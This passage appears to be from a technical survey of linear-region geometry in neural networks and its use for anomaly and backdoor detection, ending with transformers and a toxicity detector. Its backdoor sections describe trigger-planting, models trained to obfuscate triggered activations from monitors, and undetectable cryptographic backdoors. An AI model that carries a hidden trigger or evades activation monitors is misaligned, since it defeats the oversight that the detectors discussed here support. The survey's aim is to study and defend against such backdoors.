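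The third prediction matters most for anomaly detection because, if true, it could be used to detect when hidden values leave the range in which the network behaves predictably. The evidence only partly supports it. As Black and colleagues shrank a hidden vector, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. The shell appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. As they enlarged the vector, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed. They concluded that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range.

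A prediction can change without any neuron switching on or off. In the three-neuron network with outputs h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ and h₁ + h₃, scaling up the input (0.25, 0.25) changes the predicted class at (0.33, 0.33), inside the triangle of pattern 111 and before the first region boundary at (0.5, 0.5). A detector that flags dense boundaries would therefore miss many class changes where hidden values are large, and the network can also become falsely confident there.

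### Do the regions explain anything?

One objection to the polytope lens is that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they help explain what a network has learned. The comparison with untrained networks partly answers this, because the dense shell and the difference between classes both appeared only after training. The comparison shows that training arranges the polytope boundaries in a meaningful way, but not that polytopes are the best units for describing the network.

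Critics also argue that meaningful directions may be enough to interpret a network. A nonlinear function can turn one set of these directions into another, and researchers can interpret both sets without listing the regions in between. Many networks also rescale their hidden vectors before each layer, which preserves a vector's direction but could move it into a different region. Training should therefore favor features that depend only on direction.

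However, the two views are compatible. If all boundaries pass through the origin, as in a network without biases, a vector's direction alone determines its region. Regions add information beyond direction only where length also matters. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may offer little if networks mostly use linear representations. They think nonlinearity still matters because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, and then use ReLU to suppress interference between the features. They are "not sure" whether the gains justify the extra complexity.

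Clustering also handles combinations of features poorly, because it puts each input in one group. A photograph may show both a duck and a sunny day. Ideally, one could describe "duck" and "sunny" separately and then combine them, but Black and colleagues had not found a way to do this with regions. An ordinary combination of familiar features could therefore look like a new kind of input to a detector because no cluster contains it.

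### Region counts in self-supervised networks

Most measurements of linear regions use classifiers trained with labels. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) studies networks trained without labels. These networks learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. Contrastive methods, unlike self-distillation methods, also push the representations of different images apart.

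Using SplineCam, Muthivhi and van Zyl counted regions on a plane through three images from different classes. They also measured each region's area, its number of sides and how elongated it was. These are some of the results on MNIST:

| Network | Training | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | With labels | 12,817 | 88.0% |
| SupCon | With labels, contrastive | 11,349 | 85.6% |
| SimCLR | Without labels, contrastive | 4,297 | 83.5% |
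| MoCo | Without labels, contrastive | 8,731 | 66.4% |
| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 3,653 | 79.2% |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 3,730 | 67.7% |

On average, networks trained without labels had fewer and larger regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that region statistics can reliably indicate how good a network's representation is, but the table gives only weak support for this. MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR and was much less accurate. SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions but differed in accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. The average number of sides was about 3.5 for every network, so it did not distinguish them.

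Muthivhi and van Zyl also tested whether regions can give early warning of collapse, a training failure in which a network gives nearly the same representation to every input. They caused a collapse by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, about 5% of the original regions remained. The usual warning sign, a steady decline in the standard deviation of the representations, did not begin until around step 400.

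The standard deviation may have given an earlier warning than this comparison suggests, because it never rose above 0.02. The usual version of the measure first rescales each representation to length 1, and a healthy value is then about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A value of 0.02 would be healthy only if d were about 2,500, which is too large for a network with some 67,000 parameters.

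Region counts could still be a useful check during training, but they would detect a failing network rather than an unusual input. Muthivhi and van Zyl mention out-of-distribution detection as a possible application but do not test it.

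## Looking for backdoors in the regions a trigger activates

Suppose a classifier has a backdoor that makes it label images containing a small yellow square as "frog". The square is the trigger, and "frog" is the target class, the label the attacker wants. Trucks, cats and ships with the square have little else in common, so some neurons probably respond to the square and outweigh the evidence for the true class. Those neurons would be in the same state for every triggered image, so the backdoor would appear in the activation patterns as bits that these images share.

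*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a backdoor in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Training aligned the model's one learned feature closely with the trigger, while accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore miss the backdoor, even though the weights contain a feature for it.

Defenders face three tasks. Someone who trains a network on outside data wants to find the poisoned examples among the clean ones. Someone who downloads a finished model wants to know whether it has a backdoor, usually without having seen a triggered input. Someone who runs a suspicious model wants to flag each triggered input as it arrives. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defenses by stage in a similar way, and also includes methods that suppress or repair a backdoor. Success at one task is weak evidence of success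 at the others, because it is much easier to find a trigger in a dataset that contains it hundreds of times than to judge a model without any example of it.

### Triggered inputs as a flat set

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, analyze the geometry of trojans, another word for backdoors. They write an input x with a trigger as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

The mask m is 1 wherever the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, t holds the trigger's values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Every triggered input satisfies Ax = b, where A is the diagonal matrix with m on its diagonal and b = At. Wang and colleagues call the set of inputs that satisfy this equation a hyperplane. They prove that it is the network's only "Trojan region" if the attack is complete, meaning it succeeds on every input, and precise, meaning no other trigger works.

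The equation only fixes the masked values. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 color image fixes 27 of the 3,072 values, so the region it defines has 27 fewer dimensions than the input space, whereas a hyperplane in the usual sense has only one fewer. The precision condition is also impossible to meet literally, because pasting a whole photograph of a frog over a truck changes the label to "frog" too, and that photograph is a trigger under the formula. Wang and colleagues accept that real attacks rarely satisfy the conditions, and expect the real region to overlap with the ideal one. In a two-dimensional example, the target class did occupy a band around the predicted line.

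A Trojan region is a set of inputs with the same predicted class, which is different from a linear region. In the three-neuron network, a trigger that sets x₁ to 2 would move every input onto the line x₁ = 2, which passes through the regions with patterns 110, 100 and 101. The first neuron is on along the whole line, while the other two vary. So a trigger can fix a few bits of the pattern without putting all its inputs in one linear region.

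Wang and colleagues looked for such fixed bits in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a backdoor confined to known neurons. These neurons had mostly positive pre-activations when the backdoored network received triggered images, but not when it received clean images or when a clean network received either kind. A neuron that stays on for all triggered inputs acts as a linear function on them, and Wang and colleagues regard this linearity as the root cause of backdoors. However, a neuron that detects whiskers would also be on for every picture with whiskers, so a neuron that stays on is not in itself suspicious.

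### Resetting suspicious neurons during training

The analysis led to a training method called NONE, short for "non-linearity". It repeats four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and record each neuron's values on the training data.
2. Mark the neurons that behave most linearly as compromised.
3. Split each marked neuron's values into a low and a high group, treat the low group as normal, and remove training inputs whose values lie far outside it.
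4. Give the marked neurons fresh starting weights and continue training.

The published rule for the second step marks a neuron if it is on for at least 95% of the training inputs. This seems to fit the theory badly, because a neuron that responds only to a rare trigger would be off most of the time. An alternative marks the neurons whose values differ most between inputs the network classifies with high confidence and inputs it classifies with low confidence.

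The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. Across 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network, NONE lowered the average rate from 93.34% to 1.91%, while the best of four other defenses lowered it to 30.32%. On CIFAR-10, at least 98.8% of the images NONE removed were poisoned, and it found at least 99.2% of all the poisoned images. When the training data were clean, NONE lowered accuracy by 2.33 percentage points on average.

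NONE worked less well on "natural" trojans, which are patterns in clean data that happen to act as triggers. It reduced their average success rate only from 71% to 41%. It also failed against large triggers. On 32×32 images, the attack success rate after the defense was 1.07% for a 3×3 patch, 32.27% for a 15×15 patch and 99.82% for a 20×20 patch. NONE assumes that the defender controls training. When the attacker controlled training, attacks still succeeded 68% to 95% of the time after NONE was applied.

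The method also kept the success rate at about 5% or less in networks with smooth activation functions such as softplus, which have no exact linear regions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these networks, once trained, still operate in nearly linear ranges. Either way, the defense depends on unusually high values in certain neurons rather than on where the region boundaries lie.

### Following the active paths

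*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses linear regions more directly. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from an input feature to the output through neurons that are on, so the activation pattern determines which paths are active. Multiplying the weights along each active path from a feature, then adding up the products, gives the feature's slope in the affine function of the input's region.

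At (0.2, 0.3) in the three-neuron network, x₁ has two active paths to the output. The product of the weights is 1 × 1 = 1 on the path through h₁ and (−1) × (−1) = 1 on the path through h₃, so the slope for x₁ is 2. Each feature contributes its slope times its value to the output, which is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for x₁ and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for x₂. Adding these to the constant −1 gives the output of 0.3.

Høyheim and colleagues expect a trigger to make the same features contribute strongly and uniformly in every input that contains it. Their method looks for such features as follows:

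1. Compute every feature's contribution for every input in a dataset.
2. Compress the contributions to a few dimensions and group similar inputs with a clustering algorithm.
3. Take the largest cluster as normal. For every other cluster, compare each feature's average contribution with the average in the largest one, and rank the features by the squared difference.
4. Have an analyst inspect the top features for suspicious patterns, such as a single value that keeps recurring.

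They tested it on an intrusion detector, a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The network has 121 input features and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was an unusual value of "time to live", a counter that limits how many times routers can forward a packet. In one experiment the trigger changed only the highest value recorded for a connection, and in the other it also changed the lowest.

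When the trigger used one feature, the records that the network labeled benign formed two clusters, and the highest time to live differed most between them. It was 66 for all 3,233 records in the smaller cluster and for only three in the larger one. When the trigger used two features, the clusters separated less cleanly, with about 12% of the triggered records falling into the cluster of normal traffic. The features' contributions also stood out less.

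To remove the backdoor, the method compares the active weights of the two clusters. It considers only sets of active weights that occur in more than 50 records, then sets to zero the weights that connect the suspicious features to the first hidden layer along the trigger's paths. This needs no retraining. The detector's accuracy on malicious traffic changed as follows:

| Trigger | Malicious traffic | Before removal | After removal |
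|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Without trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One feature | With trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Two features | Without trigger | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | With trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 231 malicious records, so differences of half a point are not meaningful, but the recovery from almost zero to 90% is clear. Analysts don't normally consider time to live important for recognizing attacks, so dropping the feature might have worked just as well, but Høyheim and colleagues did not test this.

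The method's main requirement is a dataset in which the trigger already occurs, and a company that downloads a public model often doesn't have one. Høyheim and colleagues report that it was enough for 1% of the samples to contain the trigger. In the two clusters, however, about 8% of the records contained it, so either the analyzed sample had a higher share of triggers or the clustering set aside many ordinary records as outliers. Unlike many other defenses, the method doesn't need a separate dataset known to be clean.

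The method also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental correlation or overfitting, so an analyst has to make the final judgment. Høyheim and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves in one simulated dataset and did not compare their method with others.

The removal step may be hard to transfer to larger networks. For each record, the algorithm stores the whole set of active weights, which amounts to storing the activation pattern. It counts a pattern only if more than 50 records share it exactly. Some patterns meet this threshold here because network traffic is repetitive and the neural network is small. In the image classifiers that He and colleagues measured, almost every image had its own pattern, so no pattern would reach the threshold.

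### Counting the regions around a trigger

If triggers changed the local region density, a defender could search a network for places where the regions are unusually small or large. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020), motivated by backdoors, derives a limit on the number of regions within a distance r of an input. Its algorithm bounds, layer by layer, how much each neuron's value can change within that distance. If C neurons might switch, there are at most 2ᶜ regions. In the three-neuron network, only the first neuron can switch within 0.25 of (0.2, 0.3), so there are at most two regions.

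Zhu and colleagues tried the bound only on small networks trained on clean data to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in 6×6-pixel images, not on a backdoored network. They suggest that the places with the most regions may lie near triggers or adversarial examples, but leave searching for them to future work. However, Cole later found that, at short distances, adversarial images mostly have fewer and larger regions around them than the originals do.

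### Rivals that don't use regions

NONE and the active-paths method both find poisoned data and repair the network. Høyheim and colleagues suggest also using the active-paths method to filter inputs at runtime, but only after it has found the trigger in a dataset. Neither method can check a finished model for a backdoor without a triggered input. The pattern monitors and box scores could in principle flag triggered inputs at runtime, but the tests described earlier used unfamiliar images instead of triggered ones.

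TED++ flags inputs at runtime by comparing their hidden values, layer by layer, with those of a few clean examples. At each layer, it sorts the examples by distance from the new input and records the position of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. For an ordinary image of a frog, another frog should come early in the list at every layer. If a trigger makes the model classify a truck as a frog, the truck may start out closer to other trucks and move towards the frogs only in later layers.

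The nearest frog can still be far away, so TED++ also estimates how widely the clean examples of a class spread at each layer. If the new input lies outside that range, it gets the worst possible position. The detector then flags inputs whose sequences of positions across the layers don't resemble those of clean examples. TED++ is similar to measuring the Hamming distance to the nearest training pattern, but it uses the numerical values and follows them through the whole network.

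With only five clean images per class, TED++ had an average AUROC of 96.7% over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.8% for the next best detector. On traffic signs, the figures were 95.8% and 90.7%. IBD-PSC, the runner-up on CIFAR-10, beat TED++ on at least one attack, with 99.5% to 92.1%. But IBD-PSC was no better than guessing on an attack that affects only some source classes, where TED++ reached 99.8%.

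*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoored models without a known trigger. It trains a linear classifier on the weights of many models labeled clean or backdoored. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, the method first subtracts that network's weights, then keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. For models trained from random weights, it sorts the weights within each layer by size, because the same neuron can end up in a different place in each model.

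In five of six rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition, the classifier reached AUROCs between 89% and 100%. In the other round, the test models differed from the training models in their data and triggers, and the AUROC was 52%, barely above chance. Another entrant reached 93% in that round with a form of trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Weight classification also generally needs about 50 labeled models with the same architecture, which few people who download a model will have.

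### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Backdoors are a convenient test case for the broader problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which is recognizing when a model produces an output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. For example, a network may label a picture "airplane" because of the wings or because of a trigger, and we can't tell which from the label alone. Region-based detectors address this problem if different processes activate different neurons.

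*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects anomalies from changes in the model's loss (the training measure of error), without using hidden values. The method compares a new input with a small set of trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally. It slightly changes the model's weights many times, and each time records the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs rely on the same process, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with the trusted inputs signals an anomaly.

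They argue that a hidden process has to depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the model's behavior on normal inputs, because otherwise it would make the model less accurate on them. The hidden process's loss should therefore respond to different weight changes than the loss on trusted inputs does.

On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, the method had an average rating of 0.93, and the next best defense had 0.83. A rating of 0.5 means no improvement, and a defense that lowers the attack success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 points gets 0.93. Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest rating for each runtime detector, including the next best defense, so all of them would probably score lower in practice. With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the method's rating was 0.63 and the next best defense's was 0.59.

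The results on language models are more relevant to region methods, because the competing detectors use hidden activations. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The contextual trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer the user's occupation. The obfuscated model was deliberately trained to make triggered inputs harder to distinguish by their activations.

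| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, fully learned | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Contextual trigger | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Obfuscated model | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

TED is the predecessor of TED++. An on-off pattern records the same activations more coarsely, so a pattern detector could fail in the same way, but this comparison did not include one.

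Functional attribution takes more computation than detectors that need a single pass through the network, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation. It also needs trusted inputs for which both the model's process and its answer are normal. In their tests, its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

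### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can distinguish some backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The scope of this result depends on what the defender can see.

The result covers any model if the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Assuming digital signatures are secure, this defender can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This doesn't restrict region methods, because they read the hidden neurons.

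If the defender has the full description of the model, including the weights and training data, the proofs cover only random Fourier features, a method that fits a simple classifier to randomly chosen wave functions, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random features. Each proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. For these ReLU networks, the result also rules out every efficient test based on linear regions, because the weights determine the regions.

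The proofs with full access do not extend to deep networks whose layers are all trained on data. They also concern a dishonest trainer who tampers with the random numbers used in training, not someone who only poisons the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably remains detectable. Their definition concerns telling two models apart, so it doesn't by itself rule out recognizing a triggered input when it arrives.

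They also consider defenses that don't require detection. A client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly. Adding noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how much the trigger may change an input, but an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare for it. Training the model a little further is less reliable, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

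*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can train a working trigger detector. Training on the poisoned examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, and the defender can repeat that training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

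This guarantee applies to reconstructing a trigger, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. Like the active-paths method, it requires examples that contain the trigger, which access to the weights alone doesn't provide. Kaneko expects them to come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, or from investigations after an attack.

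## What remains of linear regions in transformers, and detectors built on it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have no exact linear regions. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its hidden vector. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and in most current models a normalization step rescales the input to each. Image transformers do the same with patches of an image instead of words.

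### Where exactness fails

In a ReLU network, fixing the on-off state of every neuron leaves an affine function. Four operations in a transformer block prevent this.

Attention is the most obvious one. To update a token, an attention layer computes a query vector q for it, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j that it can draw on. All of these are linear functions of the tokens' vectors. The output is a weighted average of the values, and the weight of token j is

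e^(q · kⱼ / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The constant τ is the temperature. The average would be linear if the weights were constant, but they change smoothly with the input. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, note that the average is generally not affine on any open set of queries.

Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own length, which is not an affine operation. The same is true of the rescaling in the box score for images.

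Most transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function. One common choice is SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises gradually from 0 to 1. A SiLU neuron doesn't switch on at a particular point, so it creates no sharp boundary.

The last obstacle is the gated unit, which the Llama models and many others use in their MLPs. It computes two different linear functions of the input x, a gate g · x and a second function u · x, and outputs

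SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Replacing SiLU with ReLU would restore the sharp boundary but not the affine map. Wherever the gate is positive, the unit would output (g · x)(u · x), which is quadratic. Suppose g · x = x₁ and u · x = x₂. At (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the unit would output 1, 4 and 9, whereas an affine function with the same values at the two ends would output 5 in the middle. The gates would still divide the layer's input space along hyperplanes, but the layer would no longer compute a single affine function in each region.

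### Soft regions

One repair is to let an input belong to several regions at once. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) starts from max-affine splines, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several affine pieces. It treats the neuron's inputs as coming from overlapping Gaussian clusters, one for each piece. Choosing the most likely cluster gives the usual hard partition, while the soft version averages the pieces, weighting each by the probability of its cluster.

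For ReLU, the pieces are 0 and the pre-activation u. The probability of the second piece works out to

eᵘ / (e⁰ + eᵘ) = sigmoid(u)

so the average is u × sigmoid(u), which is SiLU. The same calculation turns max-pooling into a softmax-weighted average. These are some values for a single neuron:

| Pre-activation u | Probability that the neuron is on | SiLU output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
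| −6 | 0.2% | −0.015 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 49.5% | −0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.86 | 3 |

In the swish function, u × sigmoid(ηu), the constant η controls how sharp the choice between 0 and u is. Swish approaches ReLU as η grows and becomes the straight line u/2 when η is 0. SiLU is swish with η = 1.

The probabilities also keep the information about distance from the boundary that, as Balestriero and Baraniuk point out, a hard choice discards.

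The sign of a pre-activation still shows which state is more likely, so we can assign a smooth network an on-off pattern, as Black and colleagues did for GPT-2. But the pattern identifies only the most likely region, while the network blends the formulas of many regions. The language model Llama2-7B has about 11,000 gates in each layer. If each gate independently had a 99.9% chance of being in its more likely state, a layer's most likely pattern would have a probability of only about 0.002%. This calculation assumes that the states are independent, which Balestriero and Baraniuk prove for their model when the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal.

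Their result also doesn't cover gated units. Softening the regions of a ReLU network gives a SiLU network, whose units compute u × sigmoid(u), with the same linear function u in both factors. In Llama, the gate multiplies a different linear function.

### One layer at a time

Another workaround is to ignore attention and study each MLP by itself, as a function of its input vector. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) does this. The regions then lie in the MLP's input space instead of the space of texts. Within a layer, all tokens pass through the same MLP, so they share one partition, but each token generally falls in a different region. A text of 500 tokens therefore has 16,000 activation patterns in Llama2-7B, one for each token in each of the 32 layers.

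This approach also makes normalization less of a problem. Without biases, every region is a cone, so dividing a vector by its length leaves the signs of all gates unchanged. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that normalization doesn't affect which region an input belongs to.

That is true of the normalization in Llama, if one folds its learned multipliers into the gate weights, but not of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. Subtracting the average turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which flips the sign of a gate that takes the second entry as its input. Even where the signs stay the same, the distances to the boundaries change with the vector's length, and the map from the original vector to the output is not affine.

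### Attention at low temperature

Attention has regions in the limit where the temperature τ goes to zero. The token with the highest score q · kⱼ then gets all the weight, and the output is that token's value. Su and Liu study this limit with tropical geometry, which uses an algebra that replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition, so a maximum of affine functions is a polynomial.

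They prove that a fixed set of keys divides the space of queries into a power diagram, the same kind of partition that a ReLU layer makes. Each key is a centre, and its radius term is its squared length. By the same calculation as for a ReLU layer, each query belongs to the key with the highest score. Some keys have no region of their own. For example, with keys at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), the last always scores 0, and at least one of the others scores higher for every nonzero query.

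The output is constant on each of these regions and jumps at the boundary, whereas in a ReLU network the formulas of neighboring regions agree on their shared face. The partition holds only while the keys stay fixed. In a real model, changing the text changes both queries and keys, and Su and Liu note that the boundaries then become quadratic.

Suppose, for example, that a token with vector x can attend either to itself or to a token with the fixed vector (2, 0), and that queries and keys are the vectors themselves. The token attends to itself when x₁² + x₂² exceeds 2x₁. The boundary is a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0), so the region outside it is not convex.

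How well does the limit describe attention at its actual temperature? The token with the largest weight is the same at every temperature, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. The output is another matter. Su and Liu prove that if the winning score leads every other score by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

D × (N − 1) × e^(−δ/τ)

where N is the number of tokens and D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other. With 1,000 tokens and the usual scaling of scores, the winner has to lead by about 11.5 for this to guarantee an error below 1% of D. When attention spreads over several tokens, the hard partition says little about the output.

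Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output of each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) lies inside the convex hull of the value vectors. This holds without taking any limit. Balestriero and colleagues use this geometric fact to bound how many dimensions the combined output of the heads can span.

### What the tropical results count

Su and Liu's main result is a count of regions. They fix the context, let one token's vector vary, take the temperature to zero, use ReLU in the MLPs and leave out normalization. With H heads, vectors of d dimensions and L blocks, the largest possible number of regions grows with the number of tokens N like

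N^(L × min(H, d − 1))

if everything else stays fixed. A single head can divide the space into at most N regions. Eight heads reading 512 tokens could make up to 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹, in a single attention layer. As with Montúfar and colleagues' folding construction, the lower bound comes from carefully chosen weights, so trained models may have far fewer.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, prove a related existence result at positive temperature. For any max-affine partition, a single attention head preceded by a linear layer can indicate almost exactly which cell each token is in, except for a small set of inputs near the boundaries. The proof constructs suitable weights but does not show that training would produce them.

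None of these results is a detector. A detector needs a score for each input, and a region count describes the whole model. The attention results suggest recording which token receives the most weight in each head, but neither paper tests whether those tokens are unusual when the input is unusual.

### Partitions that are exact in a working model

Mixture-of-experts transformers make a discrete choice that needs no idealization. A router computes an affine score for each of several MLPs, called experts, and sends the token only to the k experts with the highest scores. The chosen set changes across flat boundaries in the router's input space. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that with ReLU experts, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to the number of ways to choose k experts.

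The choice of experts is an exact region label even if the experts use smooth functions. With 8 experts, 2 of them active, a layer has only 28 possible labels, so ordinary inputs can cover them all. But a model with 32 of these layers has about 2 × 10⁴⁶ combinations for each token, so a monitor that compared all layers at once would have the same problem as one that stores every ReLU bit.

Every language model also has an exact partition at its output. The final layer, the unembedding, computes an affine score for each token in the vocabulary from the last hidden vector. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the partition's cells as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, also called a power diagram. If token j has weight vector Wⱼ and bias bⱼ, its cell has the centre Wⱼ/2 and the radius term bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4. They treat each cell as a concept. For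 the token "Dogs" in the language model Phi-2, the radius terms helped distinguish more general words from more specific ones, which distance between weight vectors alone could not do.

The cell of the last vector tells a detector only which token the model would choose next, which is already known from the output. The cells of vectors at earlier layers could be more useful. Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens is a tool for interpreting models that assigns a cell to the hidden vector at any layer, without training. They used it to recover the correct fact when a prompt contained misleading context. A detector could instead look for unusual sequences of these cells, much as TED++ follows an input's nearest neighbors from layer to layer.

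Ma and Wolfinger also caution that counting regions doesn't by itself make a model interpretable. They also cite work by Golechha and colleagues, which found that some geometric structures reported in language models appear even for random sets of concepts because the space has so many dimensions. A detector based on such a structure would need the same comparison with random data.

### Seven statistics per layer

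The main attempt to detect something in language models with linear regions comes from Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar. They wanted to recognize toxic text, such as insults and threats. For every token in every layer, their method computes two numbers from the gates:

- the share of gates that are positive
- the distance to the nearest gate boundary, which is the smallest value of |g · x| / ‖g‖ over all gates

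It then summarizes the whole text by taking the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share over tokens, and the average, minimum and standard deviation of the distance.

Suppose a layer has three gates that read x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and a text has three tokens:

| Token's vector | Gate values | Share positive | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, −1.4 | 67% | 0.60 |
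| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 67% | 0.14 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6, −0.8, 1.4 | 33% | 0.60 |

The four statistics for the share are 56%, 33%, 67% and 19%, and the three for the distance are 0.14, 0.45 and 0.26. These statistics don't record which gates are positive, so the first two tokens have the same share even though their patterns, 110 and 011, are different. The method therefore avoids the problem of unseen patterns by discarding most of each pattern.

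Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so a text of any length becomes 224 numbers, seven per layer. Llama2-70B gives 560. An ordinary classifier is then trained on these numbers, using labelled examples, to separate toxic from harmless texts. The language model needs no further training.

Balestriero and colleagues tested the method on a collection they call Omni-Toxic and compared it with six ready-made toxicity classifiers. These are some of the results:

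| Detector | AUROC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 99.18% | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers, linear classifier | 98.45% | 0.066 |
| Llama2-7B, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% | 0.005 |
| Best ready-made classifier | 82.08% | 0.008 |
| Second-best ready-made classifier | 79.87% | 0.017 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The paper's text gives 95.68% for the three-layer version, but its results table gives 94.68%. Only the table's figure is consistent with the 12.6-point lead over the best ready-made classifier that the text also gives.

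### How much the toxicity result proves

The comparison favors the new method because its classifier learned from labelled examples from the same collection as the test texts, while the ready-made classifiers learned from other data, mostly online comments. A fairer test would train another classifier on the same labelled examples, using, for example, the average hidden vector of each text. It would also show whether the gates' geometry matters or whether almost any summary of a large language model's internal values would work as well.

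Some of the signal may also come from inserted text being out of place rather than toxic, because of how the collection was built. Its harmless texts are 20,000 samples from the Pile (a large collection of documents, computer code and other text), questions from the Dolly dataset, and harmless comments from Jigsaw, a set of labelled Wikipedia comments. Its toxic texts are Jigsaw's toxic comments and the same 20,000 Pile samples, each with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. Using the same documents in both classes sensibly controls for topic, but a sentence inserted into a patent or a computer program is out of place whether or not it is toxic. Inserting harmless sentences into the harmless copies would show how much of the signal comes from the interruption.

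A text's source also partly predicts whether it is toxic. In a separate task that included about 201,000 harmless Jigsaw comments, the same 224 numbers could be used to distinguish these comments from texts from other sources, seven sources in all, with an AUROC of 99.3%. If the toxicity collection includes all of these comments, Pile documents make up only about 8% of its harmless texts, but they make up a much larger share of its toxic texts. If half of the toxic texts were Pile documents, a score based only on whether a text came from the Pile would reach an AUROC of about 71%.

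Differences in source alone can't explain the 99.18% result, because the classifier also has to separate the original documents from their altered copies. But the result depends on the mixture. On a related toxicity task that also includes the harmless comments, a linear classifier with the same features reached 89.8% for Llama2-7B and 88.1% for Mistral-7B.

Results on Jigsaw alone vary even more. With a stronger type of classifier, Balestriero and colleagues report 99.88% on the official test set, compared with 98.85% for the winner of a public competition. A linear classifier that used a tenth of the training labels averaged 86.3% on a different split. The 99.88% is surprising because they also found obviously abusive comments labeled as harmless in the training set. Near-perfect agreement with human labels is difficult if the labels contain errors like these.

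The affine formula from Balestriero and colleagues does not exactly describe the MLPs in language models. They call it exact because the smooth activation is the soft version of ReLU, but a soft region blends several affine formulas, and the multiplication in a gated unit makes the function quadratic even with hard gates. Their published code uses only the gate and leaves out the function that the gate multiplies.

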